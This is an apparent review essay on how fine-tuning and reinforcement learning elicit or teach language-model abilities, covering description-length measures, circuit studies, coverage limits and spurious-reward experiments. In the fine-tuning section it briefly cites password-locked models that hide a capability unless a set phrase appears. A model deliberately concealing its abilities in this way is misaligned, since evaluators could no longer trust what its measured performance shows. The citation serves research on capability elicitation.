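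However, the questions tested only whether a model could find an answer that the abstract made obvious. Using unfamiliar facts to plan an experiment, or to notice an error in one, would require much more. The filtered models had also learned a lot of other science, and a model that didn't know what a virus or a gene was might get far less from the same abstract.

In this experiment, the abstracts helped the filtered models much more than the circuit-broken ones. All the models had the same size and architecture, and filtering and circuit breaking each had at most a minor effect on general test scores. A model's general strength is therefore not always a good guide to how much it will gain from a document.

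### Knowing when to use a tool

A tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, can also supply content that the weights lack, but the model usually has to call the tool. It must identify when a tool is needed, choose the right one, write a valid request and use the result. A failure at any of these steps can make the tool seem useless.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied the recognition step in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sorted users' requests into eight kinds using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, such as by making a booking. For example, working out a tip and adding the total to an expense report needs arithmetic and changes a record, but needs no outside information.

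The researchers trained probes on the models' internal states for 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. Depending on the model, the probes got all three answers right for 92.5–94.8% of the requests. The researchers then gave the models a description of the scheme and four examples, and asked them to classify the same requests in words. The models got all three answers right for only 54–69% of the requests.

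But much of this information is available without looking inside a model. Simple classifiers that used only the text of the requests scored 83–86%. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request contained the number that the user wanted. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text classifiers' accuracy fell to 36–39%. The internal states contained more than the obvious cues, but the probes were much less reliable than the first test suggested.

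The gap between the probes and the models' stated answers is harder to interpret. The probes had learned the classification scheme from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models had seen only four. Some of the rules were arbitrary, such as counting a request to find a hotel as only looking for information even if the user was likely to want a booking. A model could therefore have understood what a request needed but misapplied the scheme. For Llama, the model the researchers examined most closely, the gap was 18 percentage points on whether a request needed outside information but only about one point on whether it changed something.

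Choo and colleagues gave the models no tools, so they could not test whether the models would use the right ones. A model that classifies a request badly might still call the search engine when it needs to, or it might fail to act on what the probe detects. The study is good evidence that the models contain information about what a request requires, but only weak evidence about how well they would use tools.

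Whether a tool helps weaker or stronger models more depends on how hard the tool is to use. Suppose one model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly without help and another answers 60%. Both then get a tool that always gives the right answer when used properly, and otherwise they answer as before. If the tool is easy and both models use it properly 90% of the time, they score 92% and 96%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4. If the tool is harder, and the weaker model uses it properly only 30% of the time while the stronger one still does so 90% of the time, the weaker model scores 44% and the gap grows to 52 points.

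Many AI systems also use a scaffold, a program that prompts a model repeatedly, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. Over many steps, small differences in reliability can have large effects. If a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 90% of the time, while one that does so 90% of the time completes it about 35% of the time. A scaffold that lets the model check its work and try again can reduce this difference, but only if the model can recognise its mistakes.

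## Does fine-tuning bring out an ability or teach it?

As with Holtzer's permissive and instructive signals, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught it. Suppose two models answer four-option chemistry questions. Model A knows the chemistry but misunderstands the required answer format, and model B knows no chemistry. Both score 25% before fine-tuning and 87% after, but A should need to learn less from the training examples to reach that score. Researchers can build models like A on purpose, such as the password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which perform well only when the prompt contains a set phrase.

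### Counting the bits that a model absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. It starts from the model's loss on a single answer, which in bits is

loss = −log₂(probability that the model gives to the right answer).

A model's loss is 2 bits when it gives the right answer a probability of 25%, and about 0.2 bits when that probability is 87%. The loss is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone who has the same model, because a better prediction leaves less information to send.

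During training, the researcher records the loss on each example just before the model learns from it. After training, the researcher measures L, the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of the differences:

EDL = (loss₁ − L) + (loss₂ − L) + … + (lossₙ − L).

Training may go through the examples many times, but only the losses from the first pass count. A model that merely memorises its examples therefore gains nothing, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones. With randomly shuffled answers, the expected EDL is close to zero.

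Suppose models A and B both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end with 0.2. Model A's loss drops after 3 examples, so its EDL is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits. Model B's drops only after 1,000, so its EDL is 1,800 bits. The two models have equal accuracy before training and equal accuracy after it, but B has absorbed over 300 times as much information.

The amount of training data affects the comparison. If B had trained on only 500 examples, its loss would still be 2 bits at the end and its EDL would be zero, which is less than A's. A small EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if the model has improved. Dividing EDL by the number of examples gives a second clue:

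| Training examples | EDL per example, model A (bits) | EDL per example, model B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0054 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.9 |

Real models rarely learn so abruptly. Donoway and colleagues work out a smoother case, in which a task depends on K separate facts and the model learns each one the first time it sees it. If knowing a fact saves Δ bits on a question, the expected EDL per example is about

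(Δ/u) × (1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)), where u = n/K.

With 100 facts and a saving of 1.8 bits, this comes to 0.08 bits after 10 examples, 0.54 after 180 and 0.18 after 1,000. It is low at first because the model has learned few facts that help with new questions, and it falls later because most examples repeat facts the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat a rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching, and a steady fall from the start as a sign of elicitation.

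By the same formula, if a task depends on only two new facts, EDL per example peaks after about four examples and the total is tiny. The curve would be hard to distinguish from one produced by elicitation, even though the model lacked the facts. EDL measures how much a model had to learn, so it can't separate an ability the model already had from one that takes very little to teach.

### When the model learns only the format

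Some of the early improvement may have nothing to do with the ability in question. Suppose every training answer has the form "The answer is 12", and the model can't multiply. At first, its loss is 6 bits on the opening words and 5 bits on the number. After ten examples, its loss on the opening words is almost zero, but it still can't predict the number. Its total loss per answer has fallen from 11 bits to 5, and its EDL stays at about 60 bits however many more examples it trains on, as long as it doesn't learn to multiply. EDL per example falls steadily, as it would in elicitation, even though the model hasn't become any better at multiplying.

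If the model later starts to learn multiplication, EDL per example can rise again. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens or teaching the model the format beforehand.

An average over all test questions can also hide a real gain. A rule that lowers the loss by 2 bits per question but applies to only 1% of questions lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. A model could therefore learn a rare and important skill while its EDL on a broad test hardly changed.

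### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant ability, a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

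Donoway and colleagues summarise what are probably the same experiments. These used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As training data grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Shuffling the answers reduced EDL to almost zero, so EDL was not just a measure of how much training had taken place.

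These results could be circular if researchers judge whether a model already had an ability by how quickly it learned. The best answer to this is an experiment in which researchers controlled what the model knew by first teaching it a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol. They then measured EDL on a task that needed the skill. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

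This is good evidence that earlier learning can change how much a later training signal has to supply. Similarly, embryologists could make ectoderm able to respond to the optic vesicle by first incubating it next to the neural plate. But the fine-tuning experiment shows the effect of a skill the researchers had deliberately taught. Ordinary pretraining may leave a model with only part of a skill, or with a version that works only on some questions, and it's less clear what pattern EDL would follow in those cases.

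### Training a handful of weights

Another approach is to limit how much fine-tuning can change. If training a few parameters is enough to produce an ability, most of what the ability requires must already have been in the rest of the model. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models reached more than trivial accuracy on language tasks when only a random 0.001% of their parameters were trained, which would be 10,000 parameters in a model with a billion.

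*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training far fewer parameters, just 10 to 100 chosen at random, recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. This held across different tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

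These counts are upper limits on how many parameters are necessary, since a better selection might need fewer. They are also the counts for closing only a share of the gap, so if the gap is small, closing half of it is a small improvement.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a method that cannot add much to a model. For each weight matrix, they found the few directions in which it has the strongest effect. They then trained a very short list of numbers that strengthens, weakens or mixes those directions in fixed, random combinations. Many matrices can share these numbers, so the method can change the whole model by training as few as one.

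Training only 13 numbers improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is too little to store even one bit about each of the 7,500 training problems, let alone a method for solving them. Nearly everything the model needed must therefore have come from its existing weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

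Part of the 15-point gain may depend on how the untrained model was tested. The same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without any training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers in the paper's table of results for several maths tests, which takes its baselines from another study. If a different test procedure accounts for most of the 15-point gain, then the gain was even less like teaching. The harder tests are more informative. Average accuracy across all six tests in the table rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

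The training method also mattered. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. When Morris and colleagues instead adjusted the same 13 numbers by training the model to imitate supplied solutions, it reached only 83%, and with 120 numbers it reached 84%. They attribute this to the many details of wording in a supplied solution that don't matter, which this kind of training doesn't separate from the ones that do. Whatever the reason, failure to elicit an ability with a few trained numbers can reflect the training method rather than a lack of the ability.

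Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Small changes worked much better in larger models. These differences fit the idea that a model's response to fine-tuning depends on structure it already has, though Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their findings cover only mathematics.

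The number of trainable parameters a task needs is a cruder guide than EDL to whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. Donoway and colleagues report that methods which train few parameters fall behind full fine-tuning once the model must absorb more than a certain number of bits per parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching, and nobody has yet explained the difference. At these limits, model A would need 54 to 540 trainable parameters for its 5.4 bits, and model B at most about 1,800 for its 1,800 bits. The parameter counts might therefore differ by a factor of only three or four, even though the amounts of information differ by a factor of over 300.

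### Do fine-tuned models use the same parts?

Researchers can also look inside a model before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is a group of model components that together perform one task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit that Llama-7B uses to keep track of objects. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the".

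Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Two groups identify the requested box's position in the list, a third carries this position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to find the object. They then tested whether the same 72 heads could do the task in three fine-tuned versions of the model. To do this, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, so that it carried no information about the particular prompt.

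| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random groups of heads of the same size scored about 0–1%, so the fine-tuned models still relied on the original circuit. In Goat, the circuit's heads alone did better than the whole original model. The arithmetic training examples contained no boxes, so they can't have taught the task directly. Accuracy also rose when the researchers inserted the fine-tuned circuit's internal signals into the original model, which suggests that training improved the way the heads handle positions.

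But the original heads account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and the other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models again from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads, so the additional ones must already have been in the model and taken on a new role in this task.

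Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2-small. They trained the model directly, for up to 100 passes through the data, to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the right name. The circuit's original heads performed their roles more strongly, and the heads that joined it had the same kinds of roles. Training even strengthened some heads that make the right name less probable, which is hard to explain if training was building a new circuit.

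Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences with the wrong name at the end. This damaged particular heads, including those that copy the right name, but training for a few passes on correct examples restored the original mechanism. We would expect recovery to be this quick if most of the circuit had survived.

Both groups chose tasks that the original model could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that this choice favours the conclusion that fine-tuning reuses what the model already has. They instead fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models did badly on at first, such as continuing a number sequence or finding a least common multiple.

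The circuits contained mostly the same components before and after fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. This is more like bringing FRS2 to a cell's membrane, where it can pass on a signal that previously stopped, than like adding a missing protein.

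This result is an exception to the earlier ones, although the method may exaggerate the difference. Wang and colleagues kept only the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most, so a small change in a connection's importance could move it into or out of the circuit. Finding a circuit in the original model also doesn't show that the model had the ability, because before fine-tuning the circuit reproduced the behaviour of a model that usually got the answer wrong.

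### Where the two categories break down

The evidence from circuits makes it hard to separate eliciting an ability from teaching it. In Goat, training improved existing parts and gave other parts a new role. In the mathematical tasks, the model kept most of its components but connected them differently.

EDL doesn't sharply separate bringing out an ability from teaching it either, partly because it depends on how the model is trained. If a researcher makes each training step ten times smaller, and model A then needs 30 examples instead of 3, its EDL rises from 5.4 bits to 54, even though the model started with the same knowledge. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently training extracts information, and advise researchers to keep the method fixed when they compare models. A difference as large as that between A and B would still be clear despite a tenfold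 error, but a smaller one might not. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a different test: whether the model could already produce the behaviour within practical limits on attempts, computing power and changes to the model. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creation if it makes new behaviour possible within those limits. The type of training doesn't determine which one occurs. Imitating examples can create a capability if the examples come from a stronger model, and training with rewards may only make existing behaviour more common.

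They describe four situations. In the first, the model already produces the behaviour reliably. In the second, it produces the behaviour rarely, so the behaviour appears only after many attempts. In the third, the model must first get through a series of improbable steps, which ordinary sampling seldom manages. In the fourth, the behaviour is so improbable that it is no longer useful to describe training as making existing behaviour more frequent.

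The boundary between eliciting an ability and teaching it depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows, as pass@k does. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts before training, an evaluator who allows 64 would probably describe later success as a new capability, while one who allows 100,000 would call the same training elicitation. Li and Liu accept this and say their boundary is relative to the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the amount of computing power.

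Li and Liu's test can also disagree with EDL. Consider a two-step problem like (61 − 45) × 45, which is similar to one Wang and colleagues used. A model might subtract and multiply reliably but never do one after the other without help. By Li and Liu's test, training it to do so creates a capability, because the model couldn't produce the full solution before. But if three examples are enough, its EDL is tiny and the training looks like elicitation. The model already had both component skills, subtraction and multiplication, and lacked only their combination. Wang and colleagues found that merging the circuits for the two kinds of arithmetic gave a fair approximation of the circuit for the combined problem, which suggests that such cases do occur.

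So "did the model already have the ability?" may need a different answer for each component skill and for the complete task.

### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Frog ectoderm loses its competence as it ages, and a model might similarly respond less well to fine-tuning if it is pretrained for too long. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some general tests. A 7-billion-weight version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

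The cause seems to be almost the opposite of lost competence. Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time, then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. So did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which also disturbs the weights. Old ectoderm no longer responds to a signal, whereas these models responded too much to fine-tuning and lost some of what they had learned.

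A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. A linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If someone then adds noise to the weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the error by at least

(c − σ) × σ,

where c grows with the amount of noise and the size of the network. Once σ is smaller than c, each new feature does more harm than good. With c = 0.1, for example, a feature of strength 0.05 raises the error by at least 0.0025, although without noise it would have lowered it.

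The comparison with cells depends on whether a model fails to learn the new task or forgets old ones. Springer and colleagues found both, but forgetting was more common. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its performance on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, while its results on some older language tests fell. When they chose the best learning rate for each new task in the small models, very long pretraining harmed performance on the new task itself in two of six cases.

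How developers pretrain a model also affects how it responds to fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces the fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, after which small changes to the weights have large effects. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models gain more from fine-tuning when pretraining uses stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Some base models that were worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning, so a base model's score doesn't reliably predict how well it will respond to further training.

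The damage is partly avoidable even after pretraining has ended. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtrained models deteriorated less when training shifted gradually from the pretraining task to the new one, or continued to include some of the old data. The result of fine-tuning can therefore depend on how training moves to the new task, even when the starting model and final task are the same.

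*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a closer counterpart of lost competence. Language models with more than 100 million parameters gradually became less able to learn efficiently from new text. Larger models kept this ability longer, but the study tentatively concludes that size only delays the loss. It also found signs of the loss without a change of task, when the mixture of training data stayed the same throughout.

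As the models lost their ability to adapt, more of their MLP units became almost inactive, some attention heads stopped being useful, and the weights grew larger. This correlation doesn't show that the changes caused the loss. If an evaluator fine-tunes such a model and sees little improvement, the model may have lacked the component skills, or it may have had them but become hard to train. If the developer has kept an earlier checkpoint, fine-tuning it in the same way would help distinguish these two cases.

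## Why does the same reinforcement learning improve one model and not another?

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model has to produce a correct answer itself before training can make such answers more likely. Its gains therefore depend on what it already does at least occasionally, and two models with the same low score can respond very differently to the same training.

### When every attempt fails

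A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training compares that reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

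The chance that a group of k attempts contains at least one success is pass@k. Suppose training covers 2,000 problems with a group of 16 attempts at each. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 300 groups will contain a success. If it succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, about three will, and if it succeeds once in a million, there will probably be none. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) describes this effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on physics problems. Reward raised the model's success rate on a problem only after it had sampled a correct answer to that problem.

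The analogy with embryonic induction is weak here, because the optic vesicle sends its signal whether or not the ectoderm above it can respond, whereas a model that never answers correctly never receives a reward. A model that doesn't improve after reinforcement learning may therefore be one that could have learned from rewards but never received any.

### The cost of poor coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a formal version of this limit. They compare the base model with the best model that training could reach, given the rewards and a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all possible responses, of

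(best model's probability of the response) / (base model's probability of it).

If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p and the penalty is weak, C is about 1/p. In the worst case, any method that learns about the model only by sampling from it needs a number of samples on the order of at least

min(C, e^(R/β)),

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For an answer that the base model produces once in a million attempts, a weak penalty means about a million samples. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the second term reduces this to about 22,000, but the best model under that penalty would still solve the problem only about 2% of the time.

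The proof covers a simplified kind of model, roughly one in which training changes only the last layer. It sets a minimum on the computation needed, not on the feedback. Foster and colleagues point out that a method that deliberately looks for informative answers can manage with few graded ones, even if the base model has poor coverage, but finding those answers still takes computation.

Feedback on each step can make the search much shorter. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. With a check after every step, it needs about four attempts per step, or 40 in total. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under further assumptions.

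In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked how pretraining produces good coverage. They measured the share of good responses that are at least N times less probable under the model than in the training data, so a lower value is better. They proved that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, to succeed. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

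A model can have a low average loss and still have poor coverage. Suppose one model gives 90% of good responses half the probability they should have, and the other 10% only a ten-thousandth of it. A second model gives every good response a fifth of the right probability. The average shortfall is 2.2 bits for the first model and 2.3 for the second, so the first looks slightly better. But with N = 100, the first model fails to cover 10% of good responses, while the second covers them all. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph puzzle, coverage sometimes got worse while the fit to the data kept improving. This may be one reason why a base model's score is a poor guide to how much the model will gain from further training.

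### Two operations on a string of digits

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested the role of full-solution support by controlling what three small models had learned before reinforcement learning. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, modulo 10. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. A program checks every intermediate string and the answer, and the model earns a reward only if all are correct.

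Qu taught some copies of each model only operation F, and taught others both F and G, but as separate operations. Some copies then trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Among these, the copies that had learned only F saw G only as part of a longer solution. All the copies then received the same reinforcement learning, with 150 updates and three runs each. Qu tested them on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

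| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
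| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The copy of Qwen3-1.7B that had learned both operations performed each one perfectly separately, but solved none of the combined problems before or after reinforcement learning. After training on 100 combined examples, it succeeded on 6.4% of attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning did more than make it reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

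Gemma is the apparent exception, because it rose from zero to 47.6% without any combined examples. But Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, there would be about a 64% chance that a sample of 150 contained none Gemma could solve, so its zero on the test was weak evidence that it could not solve problems of this kind. Qu arrived at this explanation only after seeing the result, but it fits how GRPO works, since a few early successes can make later ones more frequent.

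Even before reinforcement learning begins, combined examples also seem to help much more when a model can already perform both operations. In the table, the same 100 combined examples left all three F-only copies at zero, but gave the copies that could already perform both F and G success rates of 4.6% to 54.8%.

Measuring those skills proved harder than expected. The F-only copies that saw 300 combined examples scored 0–1% when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some full solutions. They may have learned it only in that setting, and testing G separately would have missed it. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that component-skill scores predict the outcome any better than full-solution support alone.

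Qu uses the two measures to distinguish three situations. A model with the component skills and some full solutions mainly needs training that makes those solutions more frequent. A model with the skills but almost no full solutions has to learn to combine them, and may need examples, hints or rewards for intermediate steps. If the model also lacks the skills, the developer probably has to teach them first. In a fourth combination, a model solves the task but fails the skill tests. This is a reason to check the tests, since the model may have used a different method or memorized the answer.

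To test whether combining the skills is the difficulty, Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it succeeds much more often than it does unaided, that would suggest it can perform the later steps but can't reach them alone. The experiments used small models and an artificial task in which the component skills were known in advance. Most mathematical problems have several valid solutions, and researchers could divide each solution into skills in more than one way.

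### Easy problems that lead to hard ones

Since Gemma's result depended on a few training problems, the choice of problems can matter as much as the model. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied this mathematically in a small transformer that could already perform each step of a task perfectly and only had to learn to combine them. When rewards depended only on the final answer, the model learned short problems, but beyond a certain length the initial training signal became exponentially weak. Supervised training that showed the intermediate steps could teach the model longer problems.

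Training on a mixture of problem lengths also overcame the barrier. As the model improved on short problems, it began to solve slightly longer ones, which then supplied the signal for learning the next length. Progress was smooth if each length was not much greater than the last, but with large gaps it stopped for long periods and then jumped. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different numbers of digits.

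Given the same set of problems, one model may therefore already solve enough of the easier ones to begin working up to the harder ones, while another cannot solve even the easiest. Stopping training early could also be misleading, because during a long flat period in performance, a model that will later improve looks the same as one that never will.

### Habits of checking and backtracking

Existing models don't come with controlled training histories, but researchers can still intervene on them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen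 reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and its improvement coincided with an increase in checking and backtracking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts, so it can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

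To test whether these habits were responsible, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or above. Fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Solutions that showed the right habits but ended in the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

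This makes it unlikely that Llama had simply learned the answers from the examples. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote the examples, and even a strong model's wrong solution can demonstrate useful arithmetic or a sensible order in which to try things. In a second experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and others that showed little sign of them, and had the same language model rewrite both sets in the same format. They trained one version of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from the first set and another on the same amount from the second. After reinforcement learning, only the version trained on the pages with the habits matched Qwen.

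So the two models had similar starting scores but differed in a way that determined how they responded to training. Similarly, the human gastruloid cells described earlier showed a graded response to activin only if they had previously received WNT. However, the evidence for the four habits comes from one game, and not all of them were equally useful in it. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the other two.

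Developers can also build this preparation into mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes a two-stage version for Llama. The first stage steadily improves mathematical reasoning. In the shorter second stage, the learning rate falls and several copies of the model train on different data to develop different styles of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which mid-training on high-quality mathematical text made Llama models substantially better both before and after reinforcement learning. Llama's weak response to reinforcement learning was therefore not a fixed property of its architecture.

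### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its accuracy started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding a particular wrong answer by 24.1, rewarding at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little with the last three kinds of reward, and some got worse.

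Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted its output, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its answers.

Prompting the models to reason in code had a similar effect. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code reasoning can't explain all of Qwen's gain from reinforcement learning, because the model still improved on MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

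Random rewards push each answer up as often as down on average, so it is less obvious how they could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 2% stops getting any upward push once it passes 2.4%, but a penalty can still push it down. A token that started at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. The rule therefore favours choices that the model already makes often.

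The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, and individual runs improved or deteriorated by chance. When they gave every answer a reward of zero, the model didn't change, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

### Did Qwen already know the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of them and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released later, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly.

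They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the test setup. Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and much of the improvement came from adapting to that format.

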